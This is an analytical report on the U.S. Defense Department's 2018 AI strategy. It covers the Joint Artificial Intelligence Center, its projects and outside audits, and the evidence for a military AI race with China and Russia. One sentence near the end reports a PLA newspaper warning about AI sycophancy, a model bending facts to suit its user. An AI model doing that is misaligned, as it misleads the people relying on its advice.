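# The Pentagon's 2018 AI Strategy: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Race with China and Russia

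## Where the strategy came from and what it says

The 2018 artificial intelligence (AI) strategy of the United States Department of Defense was the Department's first plan for bringing AI into every part of the American military. The full text is secret, but the Department published a 17-page summary on 12 February 2019, and most of what outsiders know about the strategy comes from it. In the summary, the Department argues that the armed forces must adopt AI fast because other countries, especially China and Russia, are investing in it. The Department also names a new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), as the focal point for this work and promises to lead in military ethics and AI safety.

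The strategy is an annex to the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which set the Pentagon's priorities for the following years and committed it to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy and machine learning. The National Defense Strategy underpinned the Pentagon's planned budgets for fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

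The deputy secretary of defense, the Department's second-ranking civilian, signed the most important orders. The chief information officer runs computing and networks. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees longer-term science, including the work of DARPA, the research agency that has funded AI for decades. The military services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps) run their own AI projects, so a central office has to persuade them as much as direct them.

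### Project Maven and the order that created the JAIC

Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work founded on 26 April 2017, was a model for the JAIC. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave a small team the narrow first task of providing software to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to label footage, buy or write algorithms to detect and classify objects, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military programs in 90-day sprints.

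Google was one of the contractors. Its initial contract was worth $9 million, but the company expected it to grow quickly to $15 million and eventually to $250 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Employees objected that the military could use Google's video analysis to target lethal drone strikes, and by June 2018 Google was withdrawing. Work replied that the software could also save lives, by killing terrorists before they attacked or by preventing American strikes that might cause collateral damage. He added that Google was itself working with parts of the Chinese government on AI. The protest was a problem for the Pentagon, which needed help from some of the companies that employed the best AI engineers.

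The idea of a central AI office predated the protest. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, called for one in October 2016. In April 2018, MeriTalk reported, Defense Secretary James Mattis and other officials said that a center for the Department's roughly 600 AI projects was coming. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo establishing the JAIC on 27 June 2018. He put it under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and called in the first paragraph for "boldness and alacrity while ensuring strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". Breaking Defense interpreted that wording as a response to the Google affair, which is plausible, though that reason does not appear in the memo.

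Patrick Shanahan is a different person from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who ran Maven and then became the JAIC's first director around the turn of 2019. The JAIC was created more than seven months before the summary was published. In December 2018 Deasy told a House subcommittee that the center was already "up and running" with nearly 30 people, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). In the summary, the Department also describes the center's creation in the past tense ("We established").

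### Which came first, the strategy or the law

Congress's role in the strategy is also unclear. Section 238 of the fiscal year 2019 defense authorization act, the annual law that authorizes military spending and sets defense policy, required the Department to name a senior official for AI within a year. That official was to write a detailed strategic plan, help develop ethical and legal policies, and complete a study of the field, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). GAO refers to Section 238 as the law that mandated the 2018 strategy.

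The classified strategy predates the FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act. Patrick Shanahan approved the strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), and the Department delivered it to Congress the same month, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act* gives 13 August as the date President Trump signed the act. GAO's auditors also noted that the Department issued the strategy before it set up the JAIC, which would date the strategy to before 27 June.

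The Pentagon and Congress seem to have been working on the same thing at once. A May draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515* (2018) would have created an AI oversight council under the research under secretary. The bill that the U.S. Senate passed on 18 June, nine days before the JAIC memo, already required a strategic plan, in what was then Section 226. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Jack Shanahan (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that the strategy went to Congress "in parallel" with the order for the JAIC, and that his office later borrowed language from Section 238 to frame the center's roles.

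So the strategy came first, and the Department could then offer it as an answer to the law, though an incomplete one. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) pointed out that the law had a wider research mandate than the JAIC. In December 2018, the JAIC commissioned a team from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to support its analysis.

### The argument of the summary

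The Department of Defense uses the term AI for machines that can do work that normally requires human intelligence. Its examples are recognizing patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions and taking action, either digitally or through the software behind autonomous physical systems. The definition covers both a program that predicts when a helicopter part will fail and a program that flies the helicopter. This breadth suits an office with wide responsibilities, but it gives little help in deciding which of several hundred projects count as AI. GAO found that the Department made the definition official for all its components in March 2020 and still used it in September 2021.

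The Department names China and Russia in one sentence, writing that they and other nations are making "significant investments" in military AI, some of them for uses that it considers questionable on grounds of human rights and international norms. It then argues that these investments threaten to erode American military advantages and destabilize the international order, so the United States and its allies must adopt AI to keep their position. The Department gives no spending figure, names no foreign program and does not estimate who is ahead. Two months earlier, Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, had told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. Foreign spending is a reason for concern, but it does not by itself justify faster adoption, which helps only if the systems work.

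The Department warns that failing to adopt AI would leave it with obsolete systems "irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaken cohesion among allies, lower the standard of living by reducing access to markets, and increase challenges to free societies. The claim about markets is the strangest, since the Department never explains how slow military adoption of AI would reduce access to them. It doesn't list the consequences of adopting AI badly, although it concedes later that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error". This is an example of race framing, which here means presenting AI adoption as a contest with rival states in which delay is the main danger.

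The secret version of the strategy may contain some of what the summary leaves out. GAO's auditors assessed the two texts together and found milestones and performance measures for some activities, but the summary has almost none. The summary also does not show how strong the intelligence behind its sentence on China and Russia is, or which weapons the planners had in mind. The service annexes, the plans that Patrick Shanahan told the services to write in September 2018, do not fill these gaps because the Navy's is secret and the Marine Corps restricted access to its own. The summary was also written to win over an audience. It says a good deal about maintenance and disaster relief and little about weapons, and outsiders cannot tell whether the secret version has the same balance.

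### Five lines of work and seven promises

The Department of Defense divides its approach into missions, a common foundation, a workforce, partners, and ethics and safety. Its four example mission areas are helping commanders understand a situation and decide, making equipment safer to operate, predicting which parts will break, and speeding up office work. The department wants systems that take over tedious tasks, and it says AI will "empower, not replace" those who serve.

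The common foundation consists of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud computing. It is needed because the Department expects the most important uses of AI to come from troops experimenting far from headquarters, and they cannot experiment if each unit must first build its own data store.

The Department plans separate training for senior leaders, mid-level managers and technical staff, along with faster ways to hire engineers. It also wants a culture of "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". It offers long-term funding to universities and a single portal for companies, and it plans to run joint projects with allies and contribute to open-source software.

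Ethics and safety take up about two pages, and the commitments there are specific enough to check.

| Promise | What the Department undertook | What would show that it kept its word |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | State guiding principles for AI ethics and safety, after consulting outside experts | A published set of principles, and policies that apply them |
| Robust systems | Fund research into AI with fewer accidents, less bias, less unexpected behavior and more resistance to hacking and spoofing | Funded programs, and fielded systems that fail less |
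| New testing methods | "Pioneer and share" ways to test, evaluate, verify and validate AI | Published methods in use on real systems |
| Explainable AI | Continue funding research that lets users see the basis of an output | Continued funding, and tools that operators use |
| Openness about research | Hold an open dialogue and pursue joint international research on AI safety | Shared research, including with countries outside the alliance system |
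| Global guidelines | Advocate worldwide guidelines for military AI and build military-to-military channels | A text that other states have joined |
| Fewer civilian casualties | Seek opportunities to use AI to protect non-combatants | Systems built for that purpose, and evidence of their effect |

Some of these promises are firmer than others. Outsiders can check whether the promised set of principles exists, but the Department could keep its promise to "seek opportunities" without protecting a single civilian. It promised only to continue work on explainable AI that DARPA was already funding. It set no new limit on autonomous weapons and pointed to Directive 3000.09, its own 2012 policy, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

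### How the JAIC was meant to work

The JAIC was to deliver working systems in the near term and leave long-range research to DARPA and the laboratories. Its projects came in two kinds. A national mission initiative addressed a problem that several services shared, and the JAIC ran it with its own staff and specialists on loan. A component mission initiative belonged to one part of the Department, which ran the project itself with money, tools and advice from the JAIC.

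Jack Shanahan's account of the helicopter maintenance project, an early national initiative, shows how the JAIC meant to run its projects. The JAIC first chose a problem. It picked the H-60 helicopters of the Army and its special operations forces because there was enough data to train algorithms, the return on investment could be defined, and the defense secretary had ordered better maintenance readiness. It then developed a prototype with companies and universities, using standard procedures for data, testing and cybersecurity. If the prototype worked, the JAIC would scale it up to other aircraft and vehicles, then help the services keep the software current.

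Each early project was also meant to produce tools for the shared platform, later named the Joint Common Foundation. This is why a military AI office began with wildfires. Deasy told reporters that finding fire lines meant using AI to work out what was happening across large areas of video and still images, and that much of this would apply elsewhere in the Department. The wildfire project itself reused tools from Maven. The platform depended on the Department's move to cloud computing, and Deasy told the House Armed Services Committee that the two were "mutually dependent undertakings".

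The center's authority was more limited than early coverage implied. Breaking Defense wrote that the JAIC had oversight of almost all AI efforts, because the services had to coordinate any AI project above $15 million a year with the chief information officer, which in practice meant the JAIC. But Jack Shanahan told senators that this did not give the JAIC control of the projects or their funding. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported, for example, that the new center would take over Maven, and Patrick Shanahan's memo made Maven the first national mission initiative. Yet years later GAO found that Maven's office was still under the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Deasy accepted these limits, telling FedScoop that the JAIC's success would depend on whether it could build common tools and processes that gave other offices a faster start than working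 alone.

### The reaction in February 2019

The summary came out a day after President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI, and the press read the two together. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* reported that the Pentagon had cast Chinese intelligent weapons as an existential threat to the international order. The summary's wording is milder, and it pairs China with Russia. Axios was more accurate about the intended readers. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organization, saw the passages on ethics, safety and reducing civilian casualties as making the case to technology workers that AI has "virtuous uses" in war.

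Four experts who commented on the strategy for the National Security Institute at George Mason University (NSI, 2019) were mostly favorable. Jamil Jaffer, the institute's founder, expected results in the short term. Adam Pearlman, a former Pentagon lawyer, welcomed the emphasis on private partners because the five most valuable technology companies were together worth more than three times the defense budget and held data the military lacked. Bryson Bort, who ran a security company, was less enthusiastic. He wrote that the Department had a history of struggling with fast, iterative software development, and that its contracting, culture and technology were all obstacles. He expected early successes in logistics and maintenance.

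Bort also saw a conflict between working slowly through ethical questions and urging troops in the field to experiment. Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point to Axios. The Department already faced this conflict, because the Defense Innovation Board was still drafting the promised principles when the summary appeared. Deasy told FedScoop that the Department could set up the JAIC in the meantime. Jack Shanahan agreed that the drafting "doesn't stop us from going forward", and said that his teams considered human judgment, lawful use and accountability from the first day of any project. Neither man thought Google's refusal had harmed the Department much. Shanahan said the JAIC was not working on autonomous weapons "right now", while Deasy wanted the center to support everything the Department does, including lethality.

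## What the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center delivered and what outside reviews found

The JAIC's budget rose from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021, according to GAO, for a total of about $610 million. Its authority grew more slowly, and it could still coordinate but not control the services' larger AI projects. Jack Shanahan told senators in March 2019 that the JAIC would take a greater role in the services' programs over time, "when properly resourced". Meanwhile, he wanted "early, demonstrable wins" to show what AI could do.

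### Helicopter engines and wildfire maps

Mechanics have traditionally either taken broken parts apart to find out what went wrong or checked parts at intervals based on past averages. Predictive maintenance uses old records and sensor data to identify parts that are about to fail, so mechanics can fix them first (Breaking Defense, 2019). The JAIC's first customer was the Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which flies a version of the H-60 helicopter.

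In 2011 the regiment set up a data program to work out the cost of flying a helicopter. Jason Slusser, a maintenance officer in the Army's special operations aviation command, writes in *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment* that the regiment used its data at the project's first meeting to show that one engine was the fleet's largest source of cost, maintenance and mission problems. The JAIC therefore began with "hot starts", in which an engine overheats as it starts up.

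Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the model from engine temperatures, pressures, speeds and other readings. The regiment maintained its helicopters so well that the data contained few failures for the software to learn from. The researchers partly made up for this by building the physics of the engine into the model, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021). The JAIC sent the regiment a first model in March 2019, ExecutiveGov (2019) reported. The regiment's programmers put the model on their own network and built a laptop kit so that crews in the field could download flight data and see the predictions.

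Slusser writes from the user's side, so his article is better evidence of delivery than the JAIC's own publicity. But he wrote that the regiment was still working to use the model in its maintenance decisions. Many of the codes in the maintenance records were vague or wrong, and the regiment had to build another tool to correct them. The JAIC had the same trouble, and listed "the accuracy and completeness of historical aircraft data" among its problems in a request to industry that iHLS quoted. The JAIC's project ended in September 2020, and Carnegie Mellon continued the work with the Army. Neither Slusser nor the university gives an error rate or a count of breakdowns avoided.

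The evidence for the wildfire tool is weaker. Firefighters often got new maps only once or twice a day, and a map could be more than eight hours old when it arrived. The JAIC planned to fly drones with video cameras over a fire, have software mark the burning areas, and send the fire's location to an app on firefighters' phones. It aimed for hourly updates, according to FedScoop's *Tests of wildfire-tracking AI are just months away, JAIC says*. CrowdAI (2020), which built the model, said it was in use against fires in California. FedScoop's *'JAIC 2.0' moves away from building products* reported that the National Guard had taken over the tool.

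Most of these claims come from the JAIC and its contractor. The JAIC quoted a California National Guard officer who predicted that the tool would "make a major difference", but he said this before the field tests. The Guard later started another AI project, Theia, to cut delays in getting information to wildfire crews, according to the U.S. Army's *National Guard employs AI to battle wildfires, improve disaster response*. That suggests the JAIC's tool had not solved the problem.

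The JAIC could evidently build a prototype and hand it to a willing user. Spreading AI across the Department was much harder. The helicopter project is a poor guide to that task because the regiment had been organizing its data for seven years before the JAIC arrived. Officials in the Pentagon's research office told GAO that even when a weapon program reported having data, the data were typically unusable for AI.

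### JAIC 2.0 and the Joint Common Foundation

In late 2020 the JAIC's new director, Marine Lieutenant General Michael Groen, announced a change of direction, which he called "JAIC 2.0". The center would still make some products, but it would mainly help other offices build their own. This role suited the JAIC because it could not give the military services orders but could offer them things they wanted.

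Much of what the JAIC offered was help with buying AI. It signed agreements with six companies to supply engineers and data scientists, and the Department had committed about $8.1 million under them by October 2021. It also developed Tradewind, a marketplace meant to take an office from a stated need to a prototype contract in 30 to 60 days. Other plans covered staff training, data labeling and the testing of AI systems. GAO's auditors wrote in February 2022 that it was too soon to judge whether any of this worked. The Department dissolved the JAIC less than four months later.

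The Joint Common Foundation mattered most because it was the strategy's solution to every program building its own tools from scratch. The JAIC began work on it in 2019 and opened it for unclassified projects in March 2021. Anyone with a Department identity card could join. By July 2021 it had 100 users and seven projects. Advana, the Pentagon comptroller's data platform, had at least 20,000 users in 42 organizations by that October. The comparison is rough because Advana was for analyzing data rather than building AI, but 100 users is very few for a department of that size.

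Officials blamed the slow progress on the pandemic and on problems with budgets and contracts. The Department had tied the foundation to its move to cloud computing, and in July 2021 it canceled its main cloud contract, reportedly worth $10 billion over ten years. The JAIC missed its August 2021 target for a plan with milestones and still had none in November. In January 2023, officials told GAO that they had merged the key parts of the foundation into Advana. In a September 2025 memo, the CDAO confirmed that the Department had stopped supporting the foundation and that users across the Department had adopted alternatives.

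Those alternatives may serve users better, but the evidence for that is the Department's own memo. Advana has had problems too. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found several required security controls missing from the connections between Advana and the systems that feed it data.

### What RAND found in 2019

The JAIC commissioned the first detailed outside review. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) assessed how well the Department could build or buy AI, test it and keep it running at scale. The RAND team held 68 interviews in the federal government (59 in the Department), 25 in industry and nine in universities. It also conducted six historical case studies and reviewed the Department's AI spending, but left the spending review out of the public version.

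The team found no baselines or metrics in the strategy, so nobody could tell whether the Department was making progress. The service annexes generally lacked baselines and metrics too.

The team also concluded that the Department had not given the JAIC the visibility, authority or resources to do its job. Interviewees disagreed about the center's purpose. Some wanted a library of good practice, while others wanted an agency that reported to the secretary or deputy secretary. The JAIC could not direct spending or stop a project that conflicted with the strategy. It could catalogue the Department's AI work, but Tarraf and colleagues doubted that a catalogue would help spread AI. They had no basis for judging whether the center's budget was large enough, but thought the lack of long-term commitments could hold it back.

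RAND offered two remedies. One was to give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably need an act of Congress. The other was to create a strong AI office inside each service and a council, chaired by the JAIC's director, to connect them. Under either option, the director would present to the Pentagon's top management forum at least once a year.

The study deserves some suspicion because the JAIC paid for it and it recommended giving the JAIC more power. The team also relied on the experience of companies to argue for central control, but conceded that the Department is more like a conglomerate, with services that have long been independent. Congress had just moved purchasing authority back to the services, so the first option went against recent policy. But the team also criticized the JAIC for having no five-year plan and a goal too vague to base one on.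 GAO, which had no stake in the JAIC, later found similar problems. In its 2021 survey, respondents from 20 of 39 organizations blamed unclear roles for difficulties in working together on AI.

RAND's advice on timing was hard to reconcile with the urgency of the 2018 summary. The team expected that, if the Department invested at once, AI for office work would be ready for wide use in the near term, AI that supports missions in the middle term, and most battlefield AI only in the long term. It said methods for testing AI were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of applications, particularly those where a failure could kill.

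### How GAO scored the strategy

GAO's auditors checked the strategy for ten characteristics they expect in a complete one, seven from their earlier work on planning and three from federal standards for internal control. They then applied the same test to nine related plans, including those of the military services.

| Characteristic | 2018 strategy | Nine related plans (full / partial / absent) |
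|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Full | 8 / 0 / 1 |
| Goals and objectives | Full | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Ethical values | Full | 6 / 2 / 1 |
| Workforce | Full | 8 / 1 / 0 |
| Problem, scope and method | Partial | 2 / 6 / 1 |
| Activities, milestones and measures | Partial | 1 / 8 / 0 |
| Resources and investments | Partial | 0 / 5 / 4 |
| Roles and coordination | Partial | 7 / 1 / 1 |
| External factors | Partial | 0 / 3 / 6 |
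| Risk | Partial | 0 / 4 / 5 |

The standard requires managers to identify risks, analyze them and respond to them. The strategy listed risks of AI but gave no plan for reducing or responding to them, so GAO scored this part as partial. The standard also requires a strategy to state its costs and the kinds of people, technology and money it needs. The strategy discussed resources only in general terms, so GAO scored that part as partial too. A JAIC official said the Department had not settled the resources when it issued the strategy, but could not say why the treatment of risk was incomplete.

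None of the nine related plans fully covered resources, risk or external factors. A Navy official said the Navy had not fielded enough AI to have data on its risks. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the Navy was planning to speed up adoption before it could estimate what might go wrong.

GAO gave the strategy a full score for ethical values because the Department had made military ethics and AI safety one of its strategic areas. The auditors checked what the document contained, so the score doesn't show whether the Department kept its promises.

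The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) covered the rules for managing AI and the security of AI data. Four parts of the Department and two contractors had failed to apply security controls consistently, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD IG*. The inspector general told the services to take some very basic steps, such as watching their networks for unusual activity and securing their server racks and the keys to them.

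The inspector general also told the JAIC to find a reliable way to count AI projects. In April 2021, almost three years after the Department adopted its AI strategy, the JAIC gave Congress an inventory of 685 projects and budget accounts. The inventory left out classified work as well as operations and maintenance, a category that included the JAIC's own operating budget, and the Department could not tell Congress how much it was spending on AI in total. Counting was difficult partly because offices did not agree on what AI was. Only 24 percent of the officials in GAO's survey used the official definition from the 2018 strategy, while 50 percent used one from a 2020 law.

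The Department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has closed six as implemented. The six called for fuller strategies, regular reviews, a plan for the inventory, performance measures, a plan for the Joint Common Foundation and a common vocabulary. GAO closed most of them based on new documents, including the 2023 strategy that replaced the 2018 one. The Department had abandoned the Joint Common Foundation, but GAO closed that recommendation because officials had produced a plan for the platform's replacements. The seventh recommendation, which calls for clear roles for the services and other offices, remains open. The Department issued a charter for the CDAO in November 2024 but had not published the directive on roles by August 2025, when it reorganized the office again.

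### Where the AI office should sit

The 2025 reorganization continued a dispute as old as the JAIC. The center began under the chief information officer, one step removed from the deputy secretary. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress required the JAIC's director to report directly to the deputy secretary for two years. It also let the director sign up to $75 million in new contracts through fiscal year 2025. These changes gave the JAIC better access to the deputy secretary and some buying power, but not the control over the services' AI budgets that RAND's first option would have required.

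In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which would also report to the deputy secretary. The Department merged the JAIC fully into the CDAO on 1 June 2022, along with the Defense Digital Service and the Advana team, according to Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS*. The JAIC had lasted just under four years, and at first it had looked likely to survive as a separate office under the new chief. The first CDAO chief, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and admitted that he did not yet know which "levers" to pull in the Pentagon.

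On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg said he wanted to bring AI research, engineering and deployment closer together and speed up delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion".

Jack Shanahan agreed. He told Breaking Defense that, whatever the intent, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority". He said the move would have made more sense if the Department had been much further along in using AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called the move "pretty risky". He said the outcome would depend on whether the services had already adopted AI widely enough to do without a powerful central office, and he thought the Pentagon had been too slow.

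In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, a defense official replied that the move "will not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes" and would produce "a powerful innovation engine". A former official who asked not to be named said that making AI part of ordinary business could be a good sign, since every service now had its own AI office, but that putting AI under a research chief seemed to conflict with the need to field it quickly.

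The disagreement is mostly about timing. RAND had also expected a central AI office to become less necessary as AI spread, but over ten years or more, and one company had warned RAND's researchers against decentralizing too early. Feinberg moved sooner than that timeline, though RAND based it on the technology of 2019.

The critics' best evidence is the experience of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. It too once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior defense officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered the unit to report directly to the secretary of defense, and the Congressional Research Service suggested lawmakers could consider the same for the CDAO.

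## The evidence for a race with China and Russia

The 2018 summary argues that the United States should adopt AI faster because China and Russia are investing heavily in military AI and their investment erodes American advantages. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. Contracts, for example, can show that China is buying AI but not that the systems work. The evidence is also much better for China than for Russia.

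### What Chinese leaders and Putin have said

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, President Xi Jinping urged the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that October to speed up "intelligentization", the Chinese term for bringing AI and similar technologies into the armed forces. He was still calling for this in July 2026, when he told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to Varma (2026) in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*.

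The evidence for a race with Russia is a single famous remark. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Kania (2017) quoted the remark in a study of Chinese military AI. The Associated Press reported at the time that Putin also called a monopoly on AI undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge.

Xi's words are better evidence than Putin's because Xi commands the PLA and has given it the same instruction for years, but they show only what he wants. In 2026 he talked of gradually building an intelligent military, which suggests he does not think he has one yet.

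### What China is buying

The PLA publishes many of its purchasing notices to attract suppliers, and CSET has used them for three large studies. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined contracts from 2020, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined contracts from 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid.

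| Documents | AI-related sample | Money | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, April–November 2020 | 343 of 18,354 public equipment contracts | 205 list a value, averaging $240,000 | Secret contracts, probably including all major weapons programs |
| Contracts, 2023–2024 | 2,857 | 2,090 list a value, totaling $535.5 million | Secret contracts and some from early 2023 |
| Requests for proposals, 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 | Mostly small budgets | Secret requests, and whether anything usable came of the rest |

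The best-known spending estimate comes from the 2021 study. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched contract names for 14 keywords such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", got 523 matches, and removed 180 that had little to do with AI. The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the public equipment contracts. Applied to the roughly $86 billion the PLA spends on equipment each year, that share gives an estimate of $1.6 billion a year for AI. They treated this as a minimum, since the most expensive AI projects are probably secret.

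The lower estimate is shaky because it applies a share of the number of contracts to spending, which works only if AI contracts are about as large as the others. Their average of $240,000 suggests that they may be smaller. The contracts with a listed value total only about $49 million. State-owned defense companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded about four-fifths of the public equipment contracts, and the PLA's own service branches awarded the rest. Fedasiuk and colleagues' upper estimate of $2.7 billion comes from an older CSET estimate of research spending in 2018, so the two figures are not bounds on the same quantity.

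From these figures Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was "likely on par" with American spending. They estimated that in 2020 the United States spent between $800 million and $1.3 billion on AI, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. But 35 percent of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so the fairer comparison is with the sum of the two American figures, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which would put the United States ahead. Money buys more in China, and the secret budgets could change the answer in either direction. The Department's 2018 phrase, "significant investments", is a fair description, but these figures do not show China outspending the United States on military AI.

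The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent by these counts (the study's figure is 16 percent). The value of the awards rose 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. McFaul and colleagues also found that almost three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with two or more contracts reported no state ownership. State-owned companies and military-linked institutes still dominated the top of the list, but the PLA can evidently buy from many other firms.

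The requests for proposals show most clearly what the PLA wants. It asked for AI to find American ships and submarines, to counter American space systems, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgment. Many projects had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to sort and translate the notices and checked a subset by hand. Other researchers cannot easily check the work because the notices have since gone offline and the team did not cite individual notices, which it considered sensitive.

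Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting any of this. That uncertainty matters because a program can grow quickly without being widely used. A Chinese analyst who read only the JAIC's budgets and announcements in 2021 would have seen its fast growth but missed how few people used its shared platform.

### Whether American advantages are eroding

*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department's most recent public assessment, says that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI and lists drones, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns as areas of Chinese military investment. The Department sent the report to Congress as the Department of War, a secondary name it adopted that September. The report also says that Chinese language models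 narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

These officials can read secret intelligence, which makes their judgment worth more than a count of public notices but also harder to check. The Pentagon usually has an incentive to portray its rivals as formidable, because that helps when it asks Congress for money. The incentive may have been weaker in this edition, because the administration wanted better relations with Beijing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the report departed from the language of recent editions, which had stressed the looming challenge of China's buildup. The warning about AI stayed in despite this change, so it deserves some weight. Even so, "accelerate" describes only China's pace, and whether the American advantage is eroding also depends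 on how fast the United States is moving.

By late 2026, Chinese general-purpose models were strong but some months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among models whose weights anyone can download. Two House committees reported in November that the PLA had used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training and had explored using Kimi and others on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

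Before a good AI model is useful to a military, someone has to connect it to sensors and secure networks, supply it with usable data and train officers to question its output. American companies led the world in AI throughout the JAIC's existence, but the data in the Pentagon's weapon programs remained mostly unusable. Probasco and colleagues argue that the American lead in models does not guarantee that the American military will use them better than the PLA. Model rankings are therefore weak evidence of which military is ahead. American and Chinese technology is also less separate than the idea of a race suggests. Chinese military researchers reportedly used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

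Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers, points to China's own problems: its dependence on foreign chips, doubts about the PLA's technical workforce, and a centralized command that may not make good use of AI advice. The PLA's newspaper has also raised the last concern. Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June 2026 the newspaper called AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend facts to suit its user, a "severe threat".

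CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment overall, but the estimate covers ships and missiles as well as software. The risk to American advantages looks most serious at sea and in space, where the PLA is concentrating its requests. The public evidence does not show that AI has already reduced those advantages. In January, the Department of War (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* that the American military had a "lead over our adversaries" in integrating AI.

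### Russia's drones in Ukraine

The best evidence on Russia comes from the battlefield. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own. It used a Chinese computer built around a module from the American company Nvidia. Onboard AI matters in Ukraine because both sides jam the radio link between drone and pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone does not need that link.

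The agency belongs to one side in the war and wanted to draw attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons. Its account is good evidence that Russia fielded such a drone but weak evidence of how well the drone chooses targets. A better indication of what AI guidance can do comes from the Ukrainian side. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

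Russia has used AI in a war, with fewer resources than China and considerable outside help. The Department of War wrote that Chinese state-owned firms have supplied semiconductors, radars and sensors for Russian weapons production. It also wrote that the PLA is quickly applying what it has learned from the war about autonomous platforms. Russia's experience may therefore matter to the United States mainly because China is learning from it. This evidence supports the worry that cheap autonomous weapons can make a country dangerous even if it is far behind in AI research, but not the view that Russia is a contender for world leadership in AI.

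### The case against calling it an arms race

Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, argued in *The frame problem* (2019) that "arms race" is the wrong description because AI is a set of techniques with many uses, not a weapon. A government cannot count a rival's AI and build more of it, as it can with warheads, because the same technique may appear in maintenance software, translation and drones.

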